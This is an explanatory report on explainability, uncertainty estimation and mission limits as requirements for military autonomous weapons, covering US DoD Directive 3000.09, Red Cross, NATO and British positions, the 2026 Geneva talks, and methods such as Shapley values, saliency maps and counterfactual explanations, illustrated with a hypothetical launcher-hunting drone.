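# Explainability, uncertainty estimation and mission-level constraints as requirements for military autonomous systems

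## Autonomous weapons, learned components and kinds of guarantee

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by an operator. Such weapons include ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles and drones that search an area for vehicles. Armed forces value them partly because they can keep working when an enemy has jammed the radio link to the operator. Commanders and critics both worry about unintended engagements, which are uses of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack, or with effects beyond law, orders or intent.

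That worry leads to four demands. The system should be explainable, meaning that a person can get an account of why it produced an output. The philosopher Nathan Wood notes in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) that both the US Department of Defense (DoD) and the International Committee of the Red Cross have asked for this. The system should also estimate its own uncertainty, so that its users know when an output is likely to be wrong. Its software should be secure, meaning that it meets its specification even under attack. Finally, the system should keep to mission-level constraints, the limits that commanders set for a particular mission on where, when, against what and how often it may act. These demands offer quite different kinds of assurance that a weapon is safe to use.

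### Who selects the target

Most of the debate starts from the definitions in DoD's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which depend on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may find and track potential targets, choose when to fire and home in on the target, as long as the operator makes the selection. An autonomous weapon system selects targets itself. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects targets itself, but lets an operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

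Many people instead describe the human as "in the loop" (semi-autonomous), "on the loop" (operator-supervised) or "out of the loop" (autonomous). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, matches the terms this way. Under the directive, an operator-supervised weapon is still autonomous because it can fire without anyone's approval, even if an operator can abort the attack.

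Much depends on the meaning of "specific target group". DoD gives the example of a particular formation of enemy tanks, and rules out a general class or type, such as a model of tank. The distinction can be hard to apply in practice. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected.

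None of these definitions mentions artificial intelligence. Some autonomous weapons are decades old and use little or none of it. Anti-radiation missiles home in on the radio emissions of radar stations and jammers, and close-in defence guns pick out threats mainly by speed and heading, as Wood describes. The Israeli Harpy drone, which searches for radar emitters and destroys them, dates from the early 1990s. By contrast, the V2U drone, which Russia deployed in February 2025, can use AI to perceive, select and attack targets with no operator involved, as Just Security reports. The Harpy and the V2U are both arguably autonomous under the US definition, though their internal workings are very different.

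Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the standard definition is too broad. Read literally, it covers landmines (which DoD's directive excludes by a separate clause) and perhaps trained combat dogs. But narrower definitions also have problems. In 2017 British doctrine reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed Britain to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Lundgren and Wood would keep the broad definition but restrict it to machines and add the words "if properly functioning", so that the rules still cover a weapon that breaks down.

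The same hardware can also fall into different categories depending on how it is used. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, an American drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Its maker advertises an operator "on the loop", but according to a 2023 interview with the maker's chief executive, the operator makes the final decision on each attack. In practice, the Altius therefore runs as a semi-autonomous weapon.

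On 4 September 2026 a UN expert group adopted by consensus a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems, its chair, Robert in den Bosch, reported during preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Shortly before the adoption, In den Bosch told delegates that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, according to a United Nations transcript. Lundgren and Wood think this is also too broad, since falling debris from a missile interceptor can kill people. The wording is not binding so far. The November 2026 conference gave the group two more years and postponed the decision on whether the result will be a treaty text, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

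### One decision, from sensor to weapon

In a hypothetical case, a commander sends a drone to destroy mobile missile launchers, which are heavy trucks that carry a missile, fire it and drive off. The drone may attack launchers within a 10 km by 10 km area for 40 minutes. The area contains 1,000 vehicles, 10 of which are launchers. The drone's classifier, the software that labels objects in the camera's images, recognises 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles as launchers. Those two percentages come from tests of the classifier, but the vehicle counts depend on the location, and nobody would know them exactly in a real operation.

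The drone is an autonomous weapon system because the commander has chosen only a type of target, which is not a specific target group, and left the choice of individual trucks to the machine. It also fits the UN characterisation. In den Bosch told delegates that a system stays within that characterisation if it picks its own targets from a class that people have set. If a radio link lets an operator watch and abort, the drone is operator-supervised while the link works.

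Suppose the drone passes over a truck. Its sensor, say an infrared camera, turns the scene into a grid of numbers. Some information is already lost, because a distant truck may cover only a few dozen pixels, and dust or camouflage netting can hide its outline.

The grid goes to the classifier. This is a learned component, so its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written rule for what a launcher looks like. Engineers showed a neural network many labelled pictures while a training procedure adjusted the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its labels mostly matched theirs. The result is usually opaque, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot readily follow the steps between them.

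A planner then combines several looks at the same truck, tracks its direction, and decides whether to circle again, leave or attack. The flight controller turns the chosen path into commands to motors and control surfaces, many times a second. The planner and flight controller are often conventional code, and the mathematics of flight control is well tested. Before an attack, the release logic checks that the weapon is armed, the position is inside the box, the 40 minutes have not run out, and the classifier is confident enough in the label "launcher". Meanwhile, if the link is up, the operator's display shows the truck with a frame around it, the label and perhaps a percentage.

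If the truck is a mobile crane with its boom folded along its back, and the classifier labels it a launcher, the weapon can kill the driver in an unintended engagement even if every other part works perfectly. The planner computes a good approach, the controller flies it accurately, and the release logic finds every condition met. The operator may not catch the error, because the frame and the percentage on the display come from the same classifier.

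### Scores and test results

The percentage on the display is the classifier's score. A typical network first produces one raw number for each label it knows, and a formula called softmax then turns these into positive numbers that add up to one. With raw numbers z₁, z₂ and so on, the score for label k is

exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …).

If the raw number is 3 for "launcher" and 1 for "other vehicle", the softmax formula gives "launcher" a score of about 0.88. The formula guarantees that the scores are positive and sum to one, as probabilities do, but not that the label is right in 88% of the cases that score 0.88, which has to be measured. The network also divides its scores among only the labels it has, so if its training pictures contained no combine harvesters, it may still give one a high score for "launcher".

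To turn a score into an action, designers set a threshold and treat everything that scores above it as a launcher. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed launchers. The 95% and 1% in the launcher case both result from one threshold, and a different threshold could have produced different figures from the same network. Wood assumes that armed forces acting in good faith will accept more misses to strike fewer wrong targets.

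Testers measure a network's error rate on pictures it did not see in training, to check that it has done more than memorise. These pictures usually come from the same collection as the training set, with the same cameras, seasons and types of vehicle, so the measured rate is a sound estimate only for new cases of that sort. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and tested and those in which it is used. Snow or a new lens can cause it, and so can incidental patterns in the training data. If most of the launchers in the pictures stood on bare ground and most of the ordinary trucks on roads, the network may have learned to tell them apart partly by the background, and the test would not show it.

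In war, the enemy also causes some of the shift deliberately. DoD's list of the causes of weapon failure includes decoys, spoofing (feeding a system false signals) and other enemy countermeasures. Older weapons face countermeasures too. For example, a crew can switch off its radar when an anti-radiation missile approaches. But a soldier can state the rule that such a missile follows and work out from it where the missile will go wrong. Wood argues that users of these simpler weapons need to be able to predict the weapons' behaviour but don't need an explanation of it. A learned classifier has no short rule to reason from, so prediction has to rely much more on tests.

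### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a user's readiness to rely on a system, whereas a trustworthy system does what people rely on it to do, in the conditions where they rely on it. Users can trust a system too much or too little. An operator who has watched a drone label forty trucks correctly on a clear day may accept its forty-first label in fog without checking it, and another who once saw it mistake a bus for a launcher may ignore it when it is right.

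A cleaner display can raise operators' trust in a system without reducing its errors. The reverse happens when a software fix removes errors but operators never hear of it. An on-screen explanation does not change the classifier's error rate, so it can help during a mission only by enabling the operator to make better use of the output. Wood quotes a common statement of explainable AI's purpose, which includes enabling people to "appropriately trust" their artificial partners. The word "appropriately" matters because more trust is an improvement only where the system is reliable enough to justify it.

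### Four kinds of support for a claim

Somebody who calls a weapon safe, or a classifier accurate, can have quite different grounds for it.

**Proof from stated assumptions.** Suppose engineers prove that the release logic never fires while the navigation unit reports a position outside the box. The proof covers every possible input, which no amount of test flying could do. But it covers only the reported position, so an enemy who feeds the drone false satellite signals may still get it to fire outside the box without invalidating the proof.

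A **statistical bound** is a ceiling on an error rate, stated with a level of confidence. If a release mechanism fails with probability p on each use, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, that chance is just under 5%. After 3,000 trials without a failure, engineers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The bound is valid only if the trials are independent and resemble real use, and it does not identify which particular use will fail.

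A test record describes trials of the system, including how many flights it made, on which range, in what weather and with what results. Test planners choose the scenarios and cannot sample them at random from future wars, so the record seldom yields an error rate for combat. But testing can reveal faults that nobody would have thought to account for in the assumptions of a proof.

Some guarantees rest on human judgement, as when a lawyer finds that a weapon can comply with the law of war or a commander concludes that it suits a particular mission. Such judgements are hard to check and depend on what the person knew and how much time they had. They are also unavoidable, because no proof or test can settle how much risk to bystanders is acceptable.

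A thorough test of something important is worth more than a proof of something trivial, so proof does not always rank above other kinds of guarantee. Most claims about a weapon need several kinds at once. For the claim that a drone will not strike outside its assigned area, a proof can cover the release logic, and a statistical bound can cover the navigation unit's ordinary error. Tests can cover the drone's behaviour under jamming, at least for the jammers that the testers had. The commander must judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable when a village lies 300 metres beyond the boundary.

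## What military policy requires of autonomous systems

US policy already contains three of the four requirements in some form. DoD Directive 3000.09 sets conditions that a weapon must meet before the armed forces may use it, including limits on each mission, security and a kind of explainability. It does not explicitly require estimates of uncertainty.

The directive binds the department's staff, who design, buy, test and use weapons. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not mines, cyber weapons or systems that are not weapons. Software that only recommends targets to an officer therefore seems to fall outside it, even if the officer approves nearly every recommendation.

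### The core requirements

The directive's central paragraph, 1.2.a, requires designers to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, although news reports often take it to mean that a person must control the weapon by hand. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons and even between functions of a single weapon. In the launcher case, the commander chose the box, the 40 minutes and the type of target, which may well count as enough judgment even though nobody looks at the individual trucks.

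Testing must then give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses practicable countermeasures. For the launcher drone, trials on a range without decoys or camouflage netting would not meet this requirement.

Testers must also be confident that the weapon completes its engagements within a timeframe, an area and other relevant constraints, consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must terminate the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. If the radio link is jammed, it can only terminate. To comply, the weapon must be able to detect when it is about to break a limit. That is easy for a time limit, and fairly easy for an area unless someone is faking the satellite signals. It is much harder for a limit like "only when visibility is good enough to identify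 the vehicle", because the weapon would need a reliable measure of how much fog has degraded its classifier.

The weapon must also be robust enough to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures". This requirement is weaker than it looks, because DoD defines minimising in the glossary as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". DoD adds that it does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never engaging. That is sensible, since such a weapon would be useless, but the definition contains no rule for deciding which level is acceptable.

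The next clauses require hardware and software to be designed with "appropriate" protections, in proportion to the harm that an unintended engagement or an intruder could cause. These include cybersecurity and anti-tamper mechanisms, which make it harder for an enemy who captures a drone to extract or alter its software. DoD leaves the details to a separate cybersecurity instruction and a military standard on system safety.

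The same list requires the technology in a weapon, and the data behind it, to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". "Explainable by" means that staff must be able to explain the technology, whereas in most discussions of explainable AI, the system explains its output to a person. The clause also covers technologies and data sources rather than single outputs. An engineer who can describe the drone's neural network, where its training pictures came from and how the threshold works would arguably satisfy it, even if nobody could explain why the drone mistook a particular crane for a launcher. DoD does not define "relevant personnel", who might be the operator, the test engineers or an investigator after an accident.

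Finally, the display must be readily understandable to trained operators, give "transparent feedback on system status" and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. System status could include a measure of the classifier's confidence, but a display that showed only battery level, position and current mode would also meet the requirement as worded.

### What the directive leaves out

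DoD does not require calibration in the policy paragraphs. Calibration means that stated confidence matches frequency, so that 80% of the outputs given 80% confidence are right. Paragraph 1.2.a would not expressly forbid a drone from showing "launcher, 97%" for trucks that turn out to be launchers half the time. The policy paragraphs also set no maximum failure rate and include no test of explainability, such as checking whether an explanation is faithful (describes what actually produced the output) or whether operators make better decisions with it.

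Other parts of the directive narrow these gaps. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees standards and metrics for assessing reliability, with particular attention to unintended engagements. The directive's description of this official's duties also refers to "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the performance of autonomy", so DoD does expect someone to set thresholds. But the phrase appears in a sentence about research priorities, so it looks more like a plan for research than a requirement that systems must meet. The directive contains no threshold.

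The policy delegates requirements for AI in a similar way. The Under Secretary must oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for all non-AI elements of a weapon. For the AI, the Under Secretary and the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer must together write testable requirements that put a set of ethical principles into practice. An engineer who wants to know how often a classifier may be wrong must look in the resulting documents or in the requirements for the particular weapon.

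Before a weapon is put into operational use, officials must verify that a monitoring regime will identify and address changes in the operational environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. This is the nearest thing to a rule on distribution shift. It reads most naturally as a duty on the organisation that runs the weapon, which might notice over several weeks that a new camera has raised the error rate. It doesn't clearly require a single drone to detect unfamiliar snow mid-flight.

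The directive's omission of numbers can be reasonably defended, because it covers ship guns, homing missiles and drone swarms, and no single failure rate would make sense for all of them. Failing to intercept a missile can lose a ship, while missing a truck may do little harm. This defence is weaker for calibration, because DoD could require every weapon with a learned component to report its confidence, and require testers to measure how well that confidence matches the results, without setting one number for all weapons.

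### The AI Ethical Principles

These officials must turn five principles, which date from February 2020, into testable requirements. "Responsible" means that personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use. "Equitable" means that the department takes deliberate steps against unintended bias. For a weapon, that might mean checking whether the classifier makes more mistakes with the kinds of truck common in one region.

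The "Traceable" principle comes closest to explainability. It requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how engineers developed it and how it operates, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. Like paragraph 1.2.a, it concerns understanding of the technology in general. It would help an investigator find out which pictures engineers used to train the drone, but it doesn't require the drone to give the operator a reason for each label.

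Under "Reliable", each AI capability must have explicit, well-defined uses, and DoD must test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. This is useful because it ties test evidence to a specific use. Good results on desert roads, for example, don't show that a classifier will work in a snow-covered town. "Governable" covers the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Detecting unintended consequences would often require some estimate of uncertainty, though DoD doesn't make that connection.

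### Senior review and its exemptions

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, in addition to the ordinary process for buying weapons. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals, joined by the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering for the first and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second.

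At the earlier review, the officials mostly examine designs and plans. They verify, for example, that the weapon's method of selecting targets accounts for risks to non-targets. At the later review, they need results, including evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Both reviews also include a legal check. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval.

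DoD exempts four groups from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and vessels against sudden or massed attacks, and select only materiel (equipment rather than people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by selecting only materiel;
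- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

The launcher drone fits none of these exemptions because it goes out to attack rather than defend. A ship's close-in gun with a supervising operator would normally be exempt. The exemptions cover only the review, so the gun must still meet the requirements of paragraph 1.2.a.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on intended use. A drone that can choose its own targets may avoid the review if the department intends to use it only with an operator selecting them. Combatant commanders may not later use such a weapon autonomously, or modify it to operate that way, without specific approval, but a software setting and an order may be all that separates the two uses.

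In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. The requirements of paragraph 1.2.a still apply, but senior officials do not check whether the system meets them. Congress has since required the department to notify it of any waiver and to report each year, until the end of 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, according to the Congressional Research Service.

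### The unfinished rewrite and the 2027 defence bill

These requirements may soon change. President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. It directs security agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some Biden-era restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. It also orders an update of the autonomous weapons directive and bars companies from disabling AI models that the armed forces have deployed, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*.

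Officials had 90 days, until 3 September, to rewrite the directive. DoD does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the January 2023 text remains the best public guide to US policy. A new version may exist that is not public. The law requires the Secretary of Defense to report any change and the reasons for it within 30 days, but only to the defence committees in Congress.

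The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put much of the policy into law, which the department cannot rewrite by itself. Its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027 endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft also specified some of what "appropriate levels of human judgment" would require. Systems would have to let human operators supervise them and intervene or terminate, have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and give operators adequate monitoring data.

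They would also have to keep records of "target selection data and logic". This goes further than the directive, because it concerns individual decisions. For conventional code, a log of the conditions that the release logic checked could meet this requirement. It is less clear what would count as the logic of a neural network, because an engineer can save the image, the scores and every number inside the network and still have no explanation that a person can follow.

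An operator who has lost the radio link can't supervise the system or take manual control. Rules that require both would therefore have to either forbid missions under jamming or allow automatic limits in place of the operator.

The committee would also require the senior review by law. It would make the Pentagon's operational testing office, which faces deep budget cuts, responsible for checking that weapons work against adaptive enemies. A new repository would collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These data could eventually help to supply the missing failure rates, provided that somebody also counts the uses in which nothing went wrong. The draft would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban the use of AI to choose nuclear targets. The Arms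 Control Association's account of the draft mentions no calibration requirement or maximum error rate.

A House subcommittee's proposal would have required the Pentagon to establish or revise guidelines for AI that supports or materially influences decisions about the use of force, including target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

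The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on 8 December, which was not yet law. The first two titles of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on procurement and research, include standards for networked autonomous defences against small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. No section heading in those titles corresponds to the Senate's general framework for human judgment, but negotiators may still have kept it, since rules on the use of force could also appear in a later title.

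### The Red Cross, NATO and Britain

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, described as those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Under this position, being able to explain a weapon's effects would be a condition for using it, whereas DoD treats explainability as one of several design features and qualifies it with "appropriate". Neither "sufficiently" nor "appropriate" is defined by a number or test.

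The Red Cross also wants to rule out autonomous weapons that target people. It would allow others with limits on the type of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which they are used, for example only where no civilians are present. Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. The launcher drone might meet these conditions in an empty desert, but it would be much harder to justify in a district with 990 other vehicles, many of them presumably civilian.

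NATO's members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. These resemble the five American principles, but lawfulness is a separate principle and explainability appears in a title. They are about as general as the American ones, requiring, for example, that AI applications be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The principles cover all military uses of AI, from maintenance schedules to weapons, and each ally is largely responsible for turning them into engineering requirements.

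The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 principles require that the relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in the means of doing so. Because it covers outputs, this requirement comes closer to requiring a reason for a particular label than anything in paragraph 1.2.a of the US directive. In November 2024 the ministry issued *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), a rulebook that turns the principles into duties for defence organisations, such as appointing senior officers responsible for their use of AI. Britain says that weapons which identify, select and attack targets need "context-appropriate" human involvement, a phrase about as flexible as the American one.

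### The Geneva talks after November 2026

None of these texts is a treaty. Countries have discussed one in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single country can block any result.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that early in the week of the November 2026 review conference, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, and the account of the last night is partisan but detailed. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate"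 an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions".

Countries at the UN talks ultimately agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without settling whether it will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that people might see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The less favorable view seems more accurate, because UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a legally binding agreement by the end of 2026, and the new mandate lets any country veto the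 result.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as governments did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia and the United States joined neither treaty. The existing law of war still applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty specifically requires them to be explainable or to give calibrated uncertainty estimates.

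### Whether technical requirements can be enough

The arguments over wording reflect a disagreement about what good engineering could ever achieve. Some hold that an autonomous weapon can be lawful and acceptable if people test it well and use it only in suitable conditions. Others hold that humans must make some decisions to kill, however good the machine becomes.

The case for bounded weapons starts from the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm. On this view, the law does not require a person to pick each target. Michael Schmitt's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) argues that such weapons are not unlawful in themselves. Even a weapon that distinguishes poorly could be lawful where there are no civilians, as in an attack on tanks in remote desert. The commander who chooses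 the place and time makes the legal judgment and remains responsible for it.

Its supporters add the moral premise that machines might do better than people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin pointed out in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that a robot need not shoot first to protect itself and feels neither fear nor anger. The US government made a related argument in a 2018 paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that automated functions "can allow weapons to strike military objectives more accurately" and with less risk to civilians. This is a claim about what the technology makes possible, not a record of results in combat. If it is true of a particular weapon, though, refusing to use that weapon would lead to more civilian deaths.

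Opponents reply with two kinds of objection, one of which is about performance. A classifier may confuse a crane with a launcher, and no current machine can reliably weigh military advantage against harm to bystanders. Better machines or tighter limits could in principle fix these problems, so the problems alone don't support a permanent ban.

The other replies would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that people have a duty not to delegate the authority to kill to a machine. On this view, killing someone is arbitrary unless a human has considered the reasons for that use of force, and a machine that sorts inputs into categories does not consider reasons. Fewer errors would not change this, because the wrong lies in how the decision is made.

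Defenders of bounded weapons answer that war has always included killing at a distance. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates knows nothing about the people there, and few would say that each shell needs a separate judgment about each person. Asaro's side can reply that somebody judged that particular artillery attack, at that place and time. The launcher drone, by contrast, may strike a truck that nobody knew existed when the commander approved the mission. This difference matters more as the limits on area and time widen. A mission limited to 100 metres by 100 metres for two minutes is close to the artillery case, while one covering 10 km by 10 km for 40 minutes is much further from it.

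It can also be unclear who is to blame when an autonomous weapon kills someone. Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that if a machine learns and acts in ways nobody could foresee, it may be unfair to hold the programmer or the commander responsible for a killing, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Stanciuc (2026) summarised this worry in the title of a report on the Geneva talks, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*. The usual answer is that commanders are responsible for the weapons they choose to use, even in conditions nobody tested. This seems right, but only if the commander could have known the risks, and one who received a misleading error rate has a fairly good excuse.

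The technical requirements of calibrated confidence, honest testing and firm limits would considerably weaken Sparrow's argument, because they would give the commander something definite to be responsible for. They would not answer Asaro, who would object even to a perfect machine.

In practice, the two sides are closer on weapons that attack objects. The Red Cross would permit many of these under strict limits, and reserves its absolute objection for weapons that target people. The launcher drone shows how small the difference can be, because its classifier recognises a truck, but the attack that follows will kill the crew.

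## Methods of explaining a model and tests of whether the explanation is true

The US directive calls for weapon technology that is "transparent", "auditable" and "explainable", NATO pairs explainability with traceability, and Britain wants people to understand a system's outputs. Researchers use these overlapping terms about as loosely as governments do. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) points out that there is no detailed, reusable definition of an explainable autonomous system, or of how explainability overlaps with transparency and traceability.

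Transparency, interpretability, explainability and traceability are separate properties. A system is transparent if people can inspect its parts, such as the code, the network's internal numbers and the training data. It is interpretable if someone who inspects those parts can follow how an input leads to an output. It is explainable if a person can get an account of why it produced an output, even from a separate tool. It is traceable if records let an investigator reconstruct how engineers built it and what it did on a given mission.

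The launcher drone could have one of these properties and lack another. Its maker could disclose all ten million numbers inside the classifier, but nobody could tell from them why it labelled a crane a "launcher". A tool that coloured the pixels behind the label would add an explanation without making the network easier to read. If the drone saved neither the image nor the software version, investigators could not recover that explanation after an accident. A drone that logged everything would be traceable but might provide no explanation of its decisions.

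An explanation can also be plausible but false. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the output. For example, "the truck carries a long tube" is a plausible explanation for the label "launcher". If the network responded to the bare ground under the truck instead, the explanation is unfaithful, and an operator cannot tell this from the explanation alone.

### Models simple enough to read

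The surest way to get a faithful explanation is to use a model that people can read. For example, a rule might give a vehicle three points for a long tube, two for eight or more wheels and one for standing off the road, and label any vehicle with at least four points as a launcher. The rule itself explains each label, since anyone can work out that a six-wheeled truck with a long tube, standing in a field, scores four and counts as a launcher.

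However, a camera supplies pixels rather than tubes and wheels, so a neural network usually has to find the tube first. Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that readable models often match opaque ones when the inputs are already meaningful, as in a table of criminal records, but her argument is harder to apply to a blurred infrared image.

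Luckcuck and colleagues propose a compromise that confines neural networks to narrow jobs such as vision and leaves the larger decisions to a program with written beliefs, goals and plans. In their worked example, a rover in a nuclear waste store heads for waypoint C instead of B, and an operator asks why. The stored chain of events shows that the sensors reported an obstacle on the way to B and that a rule forbids collisions. An inspector can also ask why the rover can't go to a certain spot, and the software tries out the instruction without moving the rover and reports which rule blocks it.

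In the launcher drone, such a log could truthfully show that the weapon fired because the truck was labelled "launcher", the position was inside the box and time remained. But it would not show why the classifier chose that label. If the classifier had mistaken a crane for a launcher, the log would record the other steps accurately without explaining the mistake.

### Attributing a score to features

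Attribution methods try to explain a model's output for a single input by giving each input feature a number that represents its contribution. The best-known version is based on a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee brought the idea into wide use in machine learning with *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

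With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in that set, and v(S) is the model's score when only those features are present. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature i is added to S. A Shapley value is therefore the average change in the score when a feature is added, over every order in which the features could be added.

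A classifier might use two features, a vehicle's shape and its location. Suppose its score for "launcher" is 0.1 with neither feature, 0.5 with shape only, 0.3 with location only and 0.9 with both. Adding shape first raises the score by 0.4 (from 0.1 to 0.5), and adding it second raises the score by 0.6 (from 0.3 to 0.9). The Shapley value of shape is the average over these two possible orders, 0.5. Location adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The two values add up to 0.8, the total rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

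This shows that shape mattered more than location for this score, but location still mattered a good deal. That might worry an engineer, because a launcher parked in an unusual place would lose much of its score. The values do not show that the vehicle is a launcher, because the formula uses only the model's scores. A crane that produced the same four scores would also get 0.5 and 0.3.

The numbers also depend on how an absent feature is defined. Every photograph of a truck shows a location, so to remove that feature the software has to put something in its place, perhaps grey pixels or backgrounds from other pictures. Suppose a different filler raised the shape-only score from 0.5 to 0.7 and left the other three scores unchanged. Shape would then get 0.6 and location 0.2, for the same truck and the same classifier. The amount of computation is also a problem, since 20 features already form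 more than a million sets. Tools for images therefore group pixels into patches and score only a sample of the sets.

A less demanding approach is to fit a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested this in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016) on a classifier they had deliberately trained on pictures of wolves in snow and huskies without it. When the classifier labelled a husky a wolf, the explanation highlighted the snow in the background. A classifier trained on pictures of launchers mostly on bare ground could likewise come to rely on the background.

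Saliency maps take even less computation. They colour each pixel by its gradient, which is how strongly the score would respond to a small change in that pixel. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map, so a drone could in principle show one for every truck.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives a changed input that would have led to a different output. In a common formulation, software searches the inputs that get a different label for the one (x′) closest to the original input (x). For the launcher drone, the output might be "without the tube on its bed, this truck would have scored 0.2". Seuss (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification to Enhance Trustability*, wants such statements to include the system's confidence. In one example, a system that recognizes emotions rates a face as 30% sad because something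 covers the mouth, and adds that it would rate the person 80% happy if the mouth were visible.

Anyone with the model can check a counterfactual. An engineer can erase the tube from the picture, run the classifier again and see whether the score drops to 0.2. If it does, the counterfactual is true of that pair of pictures.

But a single decision has many counterfactuals. Moving the truck onto a road might also have changed the label, and a tool that reported only the tube would lead the engineer to overrate the classifier. The closest changed input may also be useless, because pixel changes too small for a person to notice often change an image classifier's output. Designers can restrict the search to realistic changes, but the explanation then depends on what they consider realistic.

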